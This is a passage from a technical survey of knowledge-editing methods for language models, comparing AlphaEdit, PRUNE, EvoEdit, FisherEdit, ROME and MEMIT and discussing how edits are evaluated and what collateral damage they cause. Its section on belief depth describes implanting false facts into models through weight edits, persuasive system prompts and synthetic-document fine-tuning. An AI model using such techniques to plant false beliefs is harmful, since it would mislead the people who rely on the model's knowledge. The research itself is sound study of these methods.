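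Fang and colleagues made 2,000 sequential edits from CounterFact to three models. On Llama-3-8B, AlphaEdit had 98.9% reliability and 67.9% locality, compared with 65.7% and 51.6% for MEMIT. AlphaEdit's advantage was smaller on GPT-J, where MEMIT already had 98.6% reliability and locality was 75.5% with AlphaEdit and 63.6% with MEMIT. Locality on Llama-3-8B was 89.5% before editing, so AlphaEdit's projection did not protect everything in the test.

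### Whether the projection does the protecting

AlphaEdit's success may have little to do with its projection matrix, $P$. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *FisherEdit* that $P$ was almost the identity matrix in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Only a few dozen directions had eigenvalues above the default threshold, so the projection left nearly every update unchanged.

They tested this in three ways:

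- They switched off the projection and kept everything else the same. Reliability, generality and locality barely changed across most of the range of penalty strengths they tried.
- They kept the projection and varied the strength of the penalty on the update's size. A very weak penalty made all three scores collapse, and a stronger one largely restored them.
- They lowered $\tau$, so that the projection removed more directions. Locality improved, but reliability and generality fell sharply, because the removed directions also carried information that the edit needed.

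This fits the bound above. When the projection removes almost nothing, the edit can protect other facts only by staying small. The third test suggests that a stricter projection wouldn't solve the problem. The test resembles the toy example, where protecting the Pantheon removed part of the tower's own key.

Results for AlphaEdit also vary greatly between tests. All the scores below are for CounterFact, in per cent:

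| Test by | Model | Edits | Reliability | Generality | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 1,000 | 99.8 | 90.2 | 73.3 |
| Fang and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 2,000 | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 |
| *KLOD* | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 3,000 | 80.3 | 59.4 | 15.8 |
| Gupta and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 10,000 | 72.7 | 63.4 | 52.9 |
| Yang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1,000 | 100.0 | 64.2 | 66.4 |
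| *KLOD* | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3,000 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

The rows are not directly comparable. Fang et al. and Gupta et al. only test which of two objects the model considers more probable, so a locality of 52.9% is close to chance. *KLOD* requires the edited model to predict the same tokens as the original, which is much harder. But a stricter score can't explain the zero reliability on Qwen, which *KLOD* attributes to the accumulation of edits.

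Park, Kim and Jo (2025), in *Knowledge Editing with Subspace-Aware Key-Value Mappings*, also found low locality with a strict test. They used only facts that the model had answered correctly before editing and checked whether its top answer stayed the same afterward. AlphaEdit's locality on Llama-3-8B was 31.0%, barely above MEMIT's 28.2%.

Their own method, SUIT, starts from the observation that the keys of different subjects share a large component, which makes every pair of keys overlap. Park and colleagues estimated this component from the keys of 10,000 subjects, taking the directions that account for most of their total size, and removed it from the key before computing the update. They also restricted the change in the value to two directions, one supporting the new object and one supporting the old. Locality rose to 74.2%, with 99.7% reliability. Since SUIT uses AlphaEdit's formula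 for the update itself, the gain must come from the choice of key and value. Finding the part of the key that is specific to the subject seems to matter more than avoiding directions that Wikipedia text uses heavily.

### PRUNE: limiting the condition number

PRUNE (Perturbation Restraint on Upper Bound for Editing), the method of Ma and colleagues, doesn't protect any particular keys. It limits how unevenly the edited matrix stretches its inputs. The measure is the condition number,

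$$\kappa = \frac{\sigma_{\max}}{\sigma_{\min}}$$

where $\sigma_{\max}$ and $\sigma_{\min}$ are the matrix's largest and smallest singular values. Ma and colleagues ask how far a key would have to move for the edited matrix to return its old value. They prove an upper bound on this distance that rises with $\kappa$. In Llama-2-7B, $\kappa$ grew rapidly during sequential editing with ROME, MEMIT and MEND, almost entirely because $\sigma_{\max}$ grew.

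PRUNE corrects this after the edits. It adds up all the updates and looks for singular values $\hat\sigma$ of the total that exceed $\sigma_{\max}$ of the original matrix. It replaces each of these by

$$\log_\alpha \hat\sigma - \log_\alpha \sigma_{\max} + \sigma_{\max}$$

and leaves the others alone. The number $\alpha$ sets how strongly the logarithm compresses them. Ma and colleagues argue that the largest singular values mostly reflect repetition. If someone made the same edit $N$ times and simply added the updates, the largest singular value would be $N$ times as large, but the model would have learned nothing new.

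After 100 sequential MEMIT edits on zsRE questions, Llama-2-7B scored nearly zero on reasoning, summarisation and two other tasks. With PRUNE, its scores stayed close to those of the unedited model. Another test used ROME to change the definitions of concepts, which is harder than editing single facts. After 200 edits, PRUNE limited the damage, raising locality from 5.3% to 46.7%. It also raised reliability from 10.1% to 35.8%, but most of the edits still failed.

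The condition number is also a doubtful measure of damage to particular facts. The first version of the tower edit had the intended effect on both stored facts, but it raised $\kappa$ from 1 to infinity because both landmarks now have the same value, which makes $\sigma_{\min}$ zero. Ma and colleagues prove an upper bound on the disturbance, which can be high even when the actual disturbance is low.

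PRUNE has done badly over longer sequences of edits. After 2,000 zsRE edits to GPT-J, Fang and colleagues measured a reliability of 0.15% for PRUNE and 94.9% for plain MEMIT. Compressing the combined update can evidently destroy the edits themselves. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* gives another reason for caution. It finds that regularising the matrix after an edit does not change how fast the bounds on its norm grow.

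### EvoEdit: updating the projection

AlphaEdit computes its projection once, from the original model's keys. Only the $K_p$ penalty protects earlier edits, and this softer constraint grows with every edit, making the next one harder to fit. EvoEdit, from Lyu and colleagues, instead adds each batch of edited keys to the protected set.

After a batch with keys $K_t$, it finds the directions in $P_{t-1}K_t$, the part of the new keys that still lies in free space. If the columns of $Q_t$ are these directions, scaled to length 1 and at right angles to each other, the next projection is

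$$P_t = P_{t-1} - Q_tQ_t^\top$$

Suppose the toy memory starts with no protected keys. After the edit to the tower's key $(1, 0)$, the only free direction is $(0, 1)$. A later edit to the Pantheon could use only the second entry of its key, 0.8, and would not change the tower's new value. A third edit would then have no free direction.

Lyu and colleagues prove that if the method keeps every direction, the projection excludes exactly the span of all the protected keys, so later edits can't affect them. But in a real model, the 100,000 sampled keys already span the whole space, so $P$ would be zero before the first edit and no edit would be possible. Even if the method protected only its own edits, GPT-2 XL would have no directions left after 6,400 independent keys. The practical version therefore ignores weak directions, as AlphaEdit does, so the proof only bounds the error.

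Lyu and colleagues measure drift by the size of $PK_p$. In tests of up to 10,000 edits, it was several orders of magnitude larger for AlphaEdit than for EvoEdit. They report that EvoEdit matched the best methods at 2,000 edits, had better retention at 10,000, and ran up to 3.5 times as fast as existing methods. The drift measure shows that EvoEdit's projection excludes earlier edits, as it should by construction, but it doesn't show that facts outside the protected set are any safer.

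### FisherEdit: protecting important weights

Yang and colleagues drew a different lesson from their analysis of AlphaEdit. If the penalty on the update's size does most of the work, it should cost more to change weights that matter for the model's other behaviour. Their method, FisherEdit, gives each entry $W_{ij}$ an importance score,

$$F_{ij} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\left(\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_t}{\partial W_{ij}}\right)^2$$

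where $\mathcal{L}_t$ is the model's prediction error on example $t$. A weight scores highly if small changes to it would strongly affect those errors. Yang and colleagues compute the scores once, from 1,000 questions in MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. The update then minimises

$$\|\Delta K_1 - R\|^2 + \|\Delta K_p\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{i,j} F_{ij}\,\Delta_{ij}^2$$

The last term relates directly to locality because, for small changes and ignoring interactions between weights, the average KL divergence between the original and edited models' predictions is approximately $\tfrac12\sum_{i,j} F_{ij}\Delta_{ij}^2$. FisherEdit therefore penalises an estimate of the change in the model's output, instead of the change in one layer's output.

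They compared it with AlphaEdit after 1,000 sequential CounterFact edits:

| Model | Method | Reliability | Generality | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | AlphaEdit | 99.8 | 90.2 | 73.3 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | FisherEdit | 99.9 | 90.9 | 75.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | AlphaEdit | 100.0 | 64.2 | 66.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | FisherEdit | 99.9 | 71.1 | 66.7 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | AlphaEdit | 99.5 | 75.8 | 72.8 |
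| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | FisherEdit | 99.4 | 79.5 | 73.3 |

The gains in locality are small, from 0.3 to 2.4 points. On Llama, giving every weight the same importance lowered locality to 72.2% and hardly affected the other two measures, so the importance scores do help somewhat. Random importance scores made all three measures worse. The model's perplexity on Wikipedia text rose only slightly, from 10.8 after 200 edits to 11.1 after 1,000.

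On Ripple, a benchmark of how an edit affects related facts, FisherEdit's locality on Olmo was 42.3%, compared with 33.4% for AlphaEdit. Plain MEMIT scored higher, at 69.9%, but with about half the reliability. Much of its advantage in locality may come from fewer of its edits succeeding.

### What a constraint can guarantee

A strict projection guarantees that the output of $W$ stays the same for every protected key. But if the edited key $k_*$ is a linear combination of protected keys, the edit has no effect, as in the example with Paris, Rome and Berlin. If $k_*$ lies just outside their span, an exact edit is possible but large, with size $\|r\| / \|Pk_*\|$. For example, if $k_*$ and one protected key both have length 1 and their overlap is 0.95, the update must be about 3.2 times as large as it would be without the protection.

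Keys outside the protected set have a weaker guarantee. With the exact projected update, the output for such a key $k$ moves by at most $\|r\|\,\|Pk\| / \|Pk_*\|$. This bound is low if $k$ is close to a combination of protected keys, because $Pk$ is then small. Keys that Wikipedia text represents poorly, perhaps from computer code or less common languages, may have no such protection. A larger sample would cover more of them but leave less room for the edit, while a higher threshold would leave more room but cover fewer keys. FisherEdit avoids a hard boundary, but its estimate of the damage also depends on a sample and holds only for small changes.

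In GPT-style models, the tower's location and its other facts share the key $k_*$. No projection of the key can protect the other facts, because protecting that key would also prevent the edit to the location.

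## Measuring whether the fact really changed

If an edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the model should also place the tower in Italy, a short trip from the Colosseum, but still give the same height. Reliability and generality usually measure only whether the model gives the new location when asked in the original words or in a rewording, so a model can score 100% on both and still place the tower in France.

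### What should follow from an edit

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, call these further changes the ripple effects of an edit. They built RippleEdits, a benchmark of 5,000 edits with six kinds of test question. In their main example, the edit gives the musician Prince another sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

- Logical generalisation: Carminowe should now have Prince as a sibling, because the relation is symmetric.
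- Compositionality I: the professions of Prince's siblings should now include Carminowe's.
- Compositionality II: the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince, should have Carminowe as a sibling.
- Subject aliasing: the new sibling should also appear when the question calls Prince by his full name, Prince Roger Nelson.
- Preservation: Tyka Nelson, his sister, should still be his sibling.
- Relation specificity: Prince's mother should stay the same.

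The tests stay within two steps of the edit's subject or object, because the effects can spread widely. For example, moving Rome from Italy to France would change the country of every building in the city.

Cohen and colleagues tested three editing methods on five models. The methods usually inserted the new fact but often failed to update other facts that follow from it. Larger models did better, and edits to well-known subjects led to more logical errors. Stating the new fact in the prompt scored best but still left much room for improvement.

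MQuAKE, which Zhong and colleagues published in the same year, uses longer chains. Its questions, called multi-hop questions, require a model to combine two, three or four facts. A chain of three for the tower would be:

1. (Eiffel Tower, is located in, Rome), which is the edit
2. (Rome, is in the country of, Italy)
3. (Italy, has the official language, Italian)

After the edit, the answer to "What is the official language of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands?" should change from French to Italian, although the edit mentions neither a country nor a language. *RIPPLECOT* (2024) reports that edited models do worse as the number of steps grows, and that two-step questions are the hardest part of RippleEdits. *ChainEdit* (2025) reports that logical generalisation is the hardest part.

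The way models recall facts may explain some of these failures. The enriched vector at "Tower" can already contain "France", so a model need not work out the tower's country from its city, and an edit that adds "Rome" doesn't necessarily remove "France". To get from Rome to Italy without writing out intermediate steps, the model would also have to look up a second fact after retrieving the first, but much of the lookup happens in early layers that the computation has already passed.

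### Letting the model reason in writing

Many tests of multi-hop questions demand the final answer at once. One prompt reads "The name of the position held by the father of Thomas Davis Lamb is", and the next words should be "deputy high court judge". Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, argue that this hides what edited models can do. They gave edited chat models two-step questions as ordinary user messages, with no limit on how the models answered. A second language model then scored each answer from 0 to 5 for agreement with the new fact, and they rescaled the averages to 100:

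| Model | Unedited | Fine-tuning | MEND | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.4 | 17.8 | 9.6 | 55.0 | 52.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 5.0 | 16.6 | 21.6 | 64.6 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6.4 | 49.6 | 43.0 | 65.8 | 60.8 |

Most answers were either fully right or fully wrong. With ROME on Qwen3.5-9B, 56.7% received the top score and 24.2% received zero. In 81.3% of its correct answers, the model stated the first fact before the second. This makes the question easier to answer, because once the model has written "Rome", it can recall Rome's country as it would in any other text, and only the first step depends on the changed weights.

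This is a good reply to the claim that edits can't support reasoning at all, but it doesn't help when the edit has also changed facts that should have stayed the same. Ye and colleagues asked MEMIT-edited models about other attributes of the edited subject. In 70% to 75% of cases, the models gave the newly inserted object a higher probability than the correct answer, compared with 2% to 6% for unedited models. For the tower, this would be like answering "Rome" when asked who designed it. These errors probably occur because the edit is attached to a key that contains the subject but no relation.

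### Consequences that nobody has defined

Some answers that these tests count as errors may be defensible. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues object that one new sentence rarely settles what else would have to be true. This objection applies even to an example that Cohen and colleagues use to introduce ripple effects, in which they suggest that changing Lionel Messi's team might also change his league and country of residence. The league follows from the team, but the country of residence is only a good guess, since a player can live across a border.

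Logic alone doesn't remove the ambiguity. "The tower is in Rome", "Rome is in Italy" and "The tower is in France" can't all be true, but a model could restore consistency by placing Rome in France. People would reject this because they would have to give up far more of what they believe about Rome. The edit doesn't specify which beliefs to give up first, so whoever writes the benchmark has to decide, and a low score may partly reflect a difference between that person's ranking and the model's.

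This objection is much weaker for questions about a subject's other names or its unrelated attributes. If an edited model says the tower's designer was called Rome, we can tell that it is wrong without a theory of belief revision.

A researcher can also reduce the ambiguity by specifying more of the imagined world. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) write several paragraphs about each false fact they want to insert, covering its background and some of its implications. If the false fact is that gravity follows an inverse cube law, for example, the paragraphs can specify whether a year on Earth is still the same length. The test then has clearer answers, but the edit changes more than one triple.

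### Test conditions that inflate success

Even when the right answer is clear, the usual tests make it easier to produce than ordinary use does. Many of them rely on teacher forcing, in which the evaluator gives the model the question together with the correct answer and checks its prediction at each position. If $q$ is the question, $y_1, y_2, \dots$ are the tokens of the correct answer and $a_1, a_2, \dots$ are the model's predictions, then

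$$\text{teacher forcing:}\quad a_t = \arg\max_x P(x \mid q, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

$$\text{free generation:}\quad a_t = \arg\max_x P(x \mid q, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1})$$

*Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) points out that under teacher forcing, later predictions don't depend on the tokens the model produced earlier. Suppose an edit should make the model answer "Horacio Coppola" when asked whom the photographer Grete Stern married, and the model starts with the wrong first name. In free generation, the rest of the answer will probably be wrong too. Under teacher forcing, the model is given "Horacio" anyway and only has to add "Coppola". If each name were one token, it would score 50% for an answer it would not have generated on its own.

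Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, measured how much such conditions matter. They built QAEdit from 19,249 questions in three existing question-answering collections and edited models to correct their wrong answers, starting each edit from a fresh copy of the model. They scored the edits in the usual way and again under conditions closer to ordinary use, where the prompt included instructions, the model generated freely until it stopped by itself, and another language model judged the whole answer.

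Reliability on QAEdit fell from 95.6% to 38.9%, averaged over three models and up to six editing methods. Average reliability on CounterFact also fell, from 96.5% to 55.7%, so the new questions were not the main cause. The size of the drop varied widely by method. For Llama-3-8B on QAEdit, reliability fell from 98.7% to 69.1% with ROME and from 96.7% to 64.9% with MEMIT. It fell to 1.8% with GRACE and 12.1% with WISE, which both store edits in modules added to the model.

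To separate the causes, Yang and colleagues changed one condition at a time on 3,000 of the questions, using Llama-3-8B. The table gives reliability in per cent before and after each change:

| Change to the test | Prompt | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| From teacher forcing to free generation | Question only | 98.5 → 96.7 | 96.5 → 92.9 |
| From teacher forcing to free generation | With instructions | 93.0 → 85.1 | 90.7 → 78.6 |
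| From stopping at the correct answer's length to stopping naturally | Question only | 95.4 → 47.8 | 88.6 → 46.1 |
| From stopping at the correct answer's length to stopping naturally | With instructions | 78.3 → 55.6 | 70.4 → 52.9 |

Cutting off the output at the length of the correct answer hid more errors than teacher forcing did, though teacher forcing gets most of the attention. Asked when April Fools' Day ends at noon, one edited model correctly began with "April 1st" but then contradicted the edit by continuing "ends at noon on April 2nd". Another repeated the name of the first physics laureate, Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen, several times. That name is right, and the repetition reflects the model's difficulty in stopping more than an error about the fact, so the fall to 38.9% overstates how often the fact itself was wrong.

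The results were much worse for sequential editing. After 1,000 edits made one at a time, average reliability in the realistic test was 9.3%, and ROME and MEMIT scored close to zero on all three models. The comparison didn't include AlphaEdit or other newer methods designed for long sequences of edits.

### The negation test

The standard tests also lack questions to which the new object is the wrong answer. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) added some by inserting the word "not". After an edit that changes Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English, the model should complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English", but it should not give that answer when the sentence ends in "is not".

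They also reversed the test by editing the model with "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not English" and then asking what her mother language is. They tried nine methods, with 2,000 edits per dataset in batches of 100. The table shows the percentage of cases in which AlphaEdit made Llama-3-8B-Instruct produce the new object. Only the first column should be high.

| Dataset | Edit "is", test "is" | Edit "is", test "is not" | Edit "is not", test "is" |
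|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 95.6 | 73.1 | 83.0 |
| zsRE | 94.2 | 87.5 | 86.8 |
| MQuAKE | 91.4 | 53.4 | 73.2 |
| WikiCounterFact | 65.4 | 4.2 | 36.2 |

The other eight methods gave similar results on this model. Liu and colleagues describe this as a collapse on all four datasets, but WikiCounterFact is a clear exception in the middle column, where all nine methods scored between 4% and 9%. Their main results also include no baseline for the unedited model, so it is hard to know how much of the failure comes from editing. An unedited model might also complete "is not" with "French".

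In a second test, the models judged whether statements such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is English" were true or false. MEMIT successfully made 93.4% of CounterFact edits in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but the edited model judged 37.3% of the statements correctly. Guessing would give about 50%, so the model seems to have often rejected the answer it had just learned to produce.

Liu and colleagues attribute both results to what they call shortcuts. An editing method searches for a small change that makes the new object likely, and the search does not penalise producing it in the wrong sentence. They compare this to an adversarial attack, in which a tiny, meaningless change to an image makes a classifier mislabel it. On this view, the edit links "Darrieux" to "English" largely regardless of the words in between.

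ROME's formula makes this plausible, because the key is the same whether "is" or "is not" follows. The search may most easily make "English" likely after "is not" by adding support for "English" to everything about Darrieux. Ye and colleagues argue more generally that the edit specifies the output for one prompt, that many different models would produce that output equally well, and that details of the method determine which of them results.

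Liu and colleagues think the problem is inherent in this kind of editing, but an experiment by Ye and colleagues suggests that some of it is avoidable. MEMIT and its successors search for the new value in very large steps, which produce vectors unlike those in normal processing. Reducing the step size from 0.5 to 0.01 brought the vectors back into the normal range. It also made models less likely to give the new object in answer to unrelated questions, and it worked better than MEMIT-LTI, a more complicated method designed for this purpose. Ye and colleagues didn't repeat the negation test, so a smaller step may not solve the problem with negation.

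### When the old answer returns

After an edit, a model can pass every test on the new answer and still be able to produce the old one. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, call this superficial editing. In their example, a model edited to name Donald Trump as president of the United States does so when asked directly. But if the prompt begins with the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?", the model answers Joe Biden again.

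Xie and colleagues tried three kinds of text before the edit prompt: a Wikipedia summary about the old object, repetitions of its name, and a question like the one about Biden. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the old answer returned after the summary in 72.5% of cases for AlphaEdit, 70.3% for PMET (a related method), 55.0% for ROME and 52.8% for MEMIT. After the question, it returned in 34% to 40% of cases for the four methods. These rates don't show how common the problem is in ordinary use, because they had filtered the test set to keep cases where superficial editing occurs.

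Mentioning the old answer may also make any model more likely to repeat it. Unedited GPT-J repeated the false claim about Oslo in the same way, which doesn't show that it had stored the claim as a fact. But Xie and colleagues also looked inside the edited models and found that the added text weakened the new answer in the vector at the subject's last token, without making the old answer stronger than the new one there. The old answer came mainly from attention heads in later layers, which added it at the final position. Editing an early MLP layer had left those heads unchanged.

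Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, recovered old answers without mentioning them in the prompt. They trained a single mask on 3,000 edits to make each old answer more probable than the new one. The mask is a grid of zeros and ones that deletes selected entries of the edited weight matrix. The training also penalised deleting too many weights or changing the model's other predictions. They then applied the mask to edits it had not been trained on.

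The mask reversed 68% to 82% of these unseen edits in three models, for both ROME and MEMIT, by deleting 4.5% to 15.3% of the weights in the edited matrix. Before masking, the models preferred the old answer in at most 7.2% of cases. The mask was trained on other facts, so it can't contain the old answers to these, and they must still have been in the network. When Holmov and colleagues applied the mask during editing, the success rate fell from 98% to 38%, which suggests that many edits depend on the same small set of weights.

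They conclude that ROME and MEMIT suppress the old fact by adding a strong signal that attention in later layers then favours. In GPT-2 XL, the average probability of the answer rose from 0.045 for original facts to 0.87 for facts inserted by ROME. The change was much smaller in Llama-3.2, where both averages were below 0.001. Suppression would also be expected if recall is redundant.

Whether this counts as failure depends on the purpose of the edit. Suppressing the old president's name is harmless if the model reliably gives the new one when asked, but suppression isn't enough when the aim is to remove private data.

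### Belief depth

Slocum and colleagues combined several of these concerns in a measure they call belief depth, which is how closely an inserted fact behaves like one learned in the model's original training. It has three parts. Generality means that the model uses the fact in tasks only indirectly related to it, not just in rewordings of one prompt. Robustness means that the model maintains the fact under scrutiny and direct challenge. The third part is whether the model's activations represent the fact in the same way as true statements.

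They tested 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a much larger model than most editing studies use. The facts came in four degrees of plausibility:

| Type of fact | Example |
|---|---|
| Event after the training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 |
| Event before the training data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 |
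| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane |
| Obvious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

They compared three ways of inserting these facts. For weight editing, they used AlphaEdit and split each long description into many single-sentence edits. For prompting, they had the language model Claude write 20 persuasive system prompts, which are instructions placed before the conversation, and kept the most effective one. For synthetic document fine-tuning, they trained the target model on 40,000 generated documents written as if the fact were true, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages.

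**Generality.** One false fact was that bakers should bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The tests included writing software for a smart oven, describing safety rules for a commercial bakery and estimating a bakery's equipment maintenance budget, which depends on how fast its ovens wear out. Prompting and synthetic documents both led models to use the false facts in such tasks, but failed for many of the obviously false ones. AlphaEdit mostly failed. It often inserted one aspect of a fact without the rest, and giving it more rewordings of each claim did not consistently help.

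The comparison is somewhat unfair to AlphaEdit, which was designed to change triples, not to insert a description several paragraphs long. The result shows that many single-sentence edits don't produce a coherent account of a changed world, but it is weaker evidence about editing a single triple.

**Robustness.** The researchers also challenged the models. They told each model that some of its training had been false and that it should answer from first principles, asked it to find errors in a text based on the false fact, and had another model argue against the fact over four turns. Prompting did much worse under these challenges, with models often giving up the fact, and weight editing also did badly. Models trained on synthetic documents usually kept the fact, and some tried to convince the opposing model of it.

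Longer reasoning made little difference either. Slocum and colleagues repeated the experiment on six facts with Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before answering, and let it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens. In one case, the model wrote that 350°F was common advice for cakes but still settled on 450°F.

**Internal representation.** A probe trained on 200 ordinary true and false statements learned to tell from the model's activations which were true. It usually classified the inserted false claims as true and the original facts as false, whether the claims were inserted by prompting or by training on synthetic documents. But the prompted models abandoned many of the same claims under pressure, so passing this test is not enough to show that a fact has really changed.

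Slocum and colleagues ran a stricter test on a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, after inserting 20 false and 20 true facts into it. They trained probes to distinguish false facts from true ones, testing each probe on a fact left out of its training. The probes identified most of the false facts, whichever method had inserted them. But when the facts were inserted using synthetic documents, the probes missed all the false events dated after the end of the model's training data and three of the five dated before it.

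Even the best method depends heavily on how plausible the fact was to the model before the edit. The probability that the original model assigned to the false answer explained about 60% of the variation in success on most of the tests. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it, so testing with physics questions alone would have suggested that the edit had worked.

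The stricter probes may also be detecting something other than truth. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text, and Slocum and colleagues suspect that the probes picked up on this. If so, the probes detect how the model learned a fact rather than whether it treats the fact as true.

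## Measuring what else the edit damaged

A model edited to say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome may pass every test of that edit and still be worse at arithmetic than before. Researchers look for such damage with tests that range from facts similar to the edited one to less related tasks, such as exams and programming. An edited model that looks unharmed on one kind of test can be useless on another.

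### Neighbouring subjects

Locality tests on neighbouring subjects, such as the Louvre after an edit about the Eiffel Tower, can detect small side effects early. They don't cover other facts about the tower itself, such as its height or architect, which need separate tests such as the FINE-KED benchmark. They also don't measure any ability other than recalling facts.

These tests can miss severe damage. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, Anand (2026) made 1,000 sequential edits with five pairings of model and method. In three of the five, accuracy on MMLU fell to the level of guessing, but edit success stayed at 1.00 and locality looked normal. This may be partly because many tests only compare the probabilities of two answers, and a model can rank those correctly even if it can't write a sentence.

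A locality score is also hard to interpret without the unedited model's score beside it. He, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Rethinking Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, give Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a locality of 14.3% on zsRE before any editing. Their score probably measures whether answers are correct, not whether they match the unedited model's, since the unedited model would then score 100%. AlphaEdit's 8.4% on the same test would then mean that the edited model still gave more than half as many correct answers as the original, a smaller loss than 8.4% suggests on its own.

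### Composite scores

Many papers combine reliability, generality and locality into one number, often the harmonic mean. Suppose a method scores 0.99, 0.95 and 0.60. Its harmonic mean is

$$\frac{3}{\frac{1}{0.99} + \frac{1}{0.95} + \frac{1}{0.60}} \approx 0.80$$

A method that scores 0.80 on all three measures gets the same composite score. If locality is the share of neighbouring answers that stayed the same, the method with the uneven scores changed two in five of them and the other changed one in five. The composite score does not show this difference. The ordinary mean makes the method with the uneven scores look better than the other, at 0.85 against 0.80.

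In *Edit Less, Achieve More*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025) made 1,000 zsRE edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct with AlphaEdit and measured 0.93 for reliability, 0.84 for generality and 0.58 for locality. The harmonic mean of 0.75 looks respectable, even though locality is much lower. After another 500 edits, the three scores fell to 0.62, 0.54 and 0.14.

A method that does almost nothing can also score well on an ordinary mean. In *EtCon*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied 1,000 CounterFact edits to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and judged freely generated answers. GRACE, which stores edits in a module added to the model, had a reliability of 1.9% and a locality of 36.8%, close to the unedited model's 36.9%. Its average over the three measures was 13.3%, the second best of six methods. The unedited model averaged 12.8%, higher than four of the six.

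### KL divergence on general text

To look for damage beyond a chosen set of questions, a researcher can run the original and edited models on ordinary text, such as Wikipedia articles, and compute the KL divergence between their next-token predictions at every token. This requires no answer key, but it doesn't distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. For example, the KL divergence is positive even if the edit only made the model slightly more likely to write "begin" instead of "start".

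The larger problem is how to summarise so many values. Suppose a text has 100,000 tokens, and an edit changes the model's predictions at only ten of them, with a KL divergence of 10 at each. A value of 10 is very high. It can occur when the edited model is almost certain of a token to which the original gave a probability of $e^{-10}$, or about 1 in 22,000. But the mean over the text is

$$\frac{10 \times 10 + 99{,}990 \times 0}{100{,}000} = 0.001$$

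The mean would also be about 0.001 if the model had changed slightly at every position, from an even choice between two words to a 52:48 preference, instead of failing severely at ten positions.

High percentiles don't help here. Since 99.99% of these tokens have a KL divergence of zero, the 99th percentile is also zero. Only the maximum or a list of the most affected tokens would reveal the problem. If the ten tokens are the only places where the text gives the Louvre's location, the edit has changed that fact every time it came up. General text may also never mention the subjects an edit affects, in which case even the maximum will be low, so it makes sense to add text about related subjects and report those results separately.

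### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})\right)$$

where $x_1, \dots, x_N$ are the tokens of the text. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10. Lower values are better.

Unlike KL divergence, perplexity depends only on the probability of the token that actually comes next, so improvements can cancel losses. If an edit raises one token's probability from 0.2 to 0.4 and lowers another's from 0.4 to 0.2, perplexity stays the same, while the KL divergence is positive at both positions. Perplexity also averages over all tokens, so large losses on a few of them barely change it. If ten correct tokens out of 100,000 became 22,000 times less probable, a perplexity of 10 would rise only to 10.01.

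Perplexity is much better at detecting collapse. *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (2024) used ROME to make single CounterFact edits to GPT-J, starting from a fresh copy of the model each time. Certain edits raised perplexity to extreme values, and one of the affected models could write only meaningless text. A few such cases would barely change the average reliability or locality over thousands of separate edits, so tests of single edits should also report the worst result.

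When the damage is less extreme, perplexity and other tests can give sharply different results. The table shows some of Anand's results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after 1,000 edits. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that trains small low-rank additions to the weights, and "gentle" means cautious settings.

| Change to the model | Perplexity | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.80 | 62.8% |
| MEMIT | 11.49 | 60.5% |
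| Gentle LoRA | 28.96 | 62.8% |
| AlphaEdit | 30.70 | 27.5% |
| Random noise, strongest setting | 25.97 | 37.3% |

An edited model with a perplexity near 30 could have an unchanged exam score or one no better than guessing. One possible reason is that fine-tuning on short factual sentences changes the style of text a model predicts, which raises perplexity without making the model worse at choosing between four answers.

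Perplexity can't be calculated exactly for some models, so *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports accuracy on six benchmarks instead and finds no observable loss after editing.

### Benchmarks of reasoning, coding and instruction following

Benchmarks test abilities that people use, so a large fall in scores is easier to interpret than a change in KL divergence. An early study of this kind, *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models* (Gu, Xu and colleagues, 2024), applied four editing methods to GPT-2 XL and two Llama models with seven billion parameters, then tested them on eight tasks, including maths problems, summarisation and dialogue. A single edit with the knowledge-neuron method reduced LLaMA-1's scores on all eight to nearly zero. With ROME, scores fluctuated but tended to fall as edits accumulated. MEND and MEMIT usually did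 more damage when they inserted more facts in one batch.

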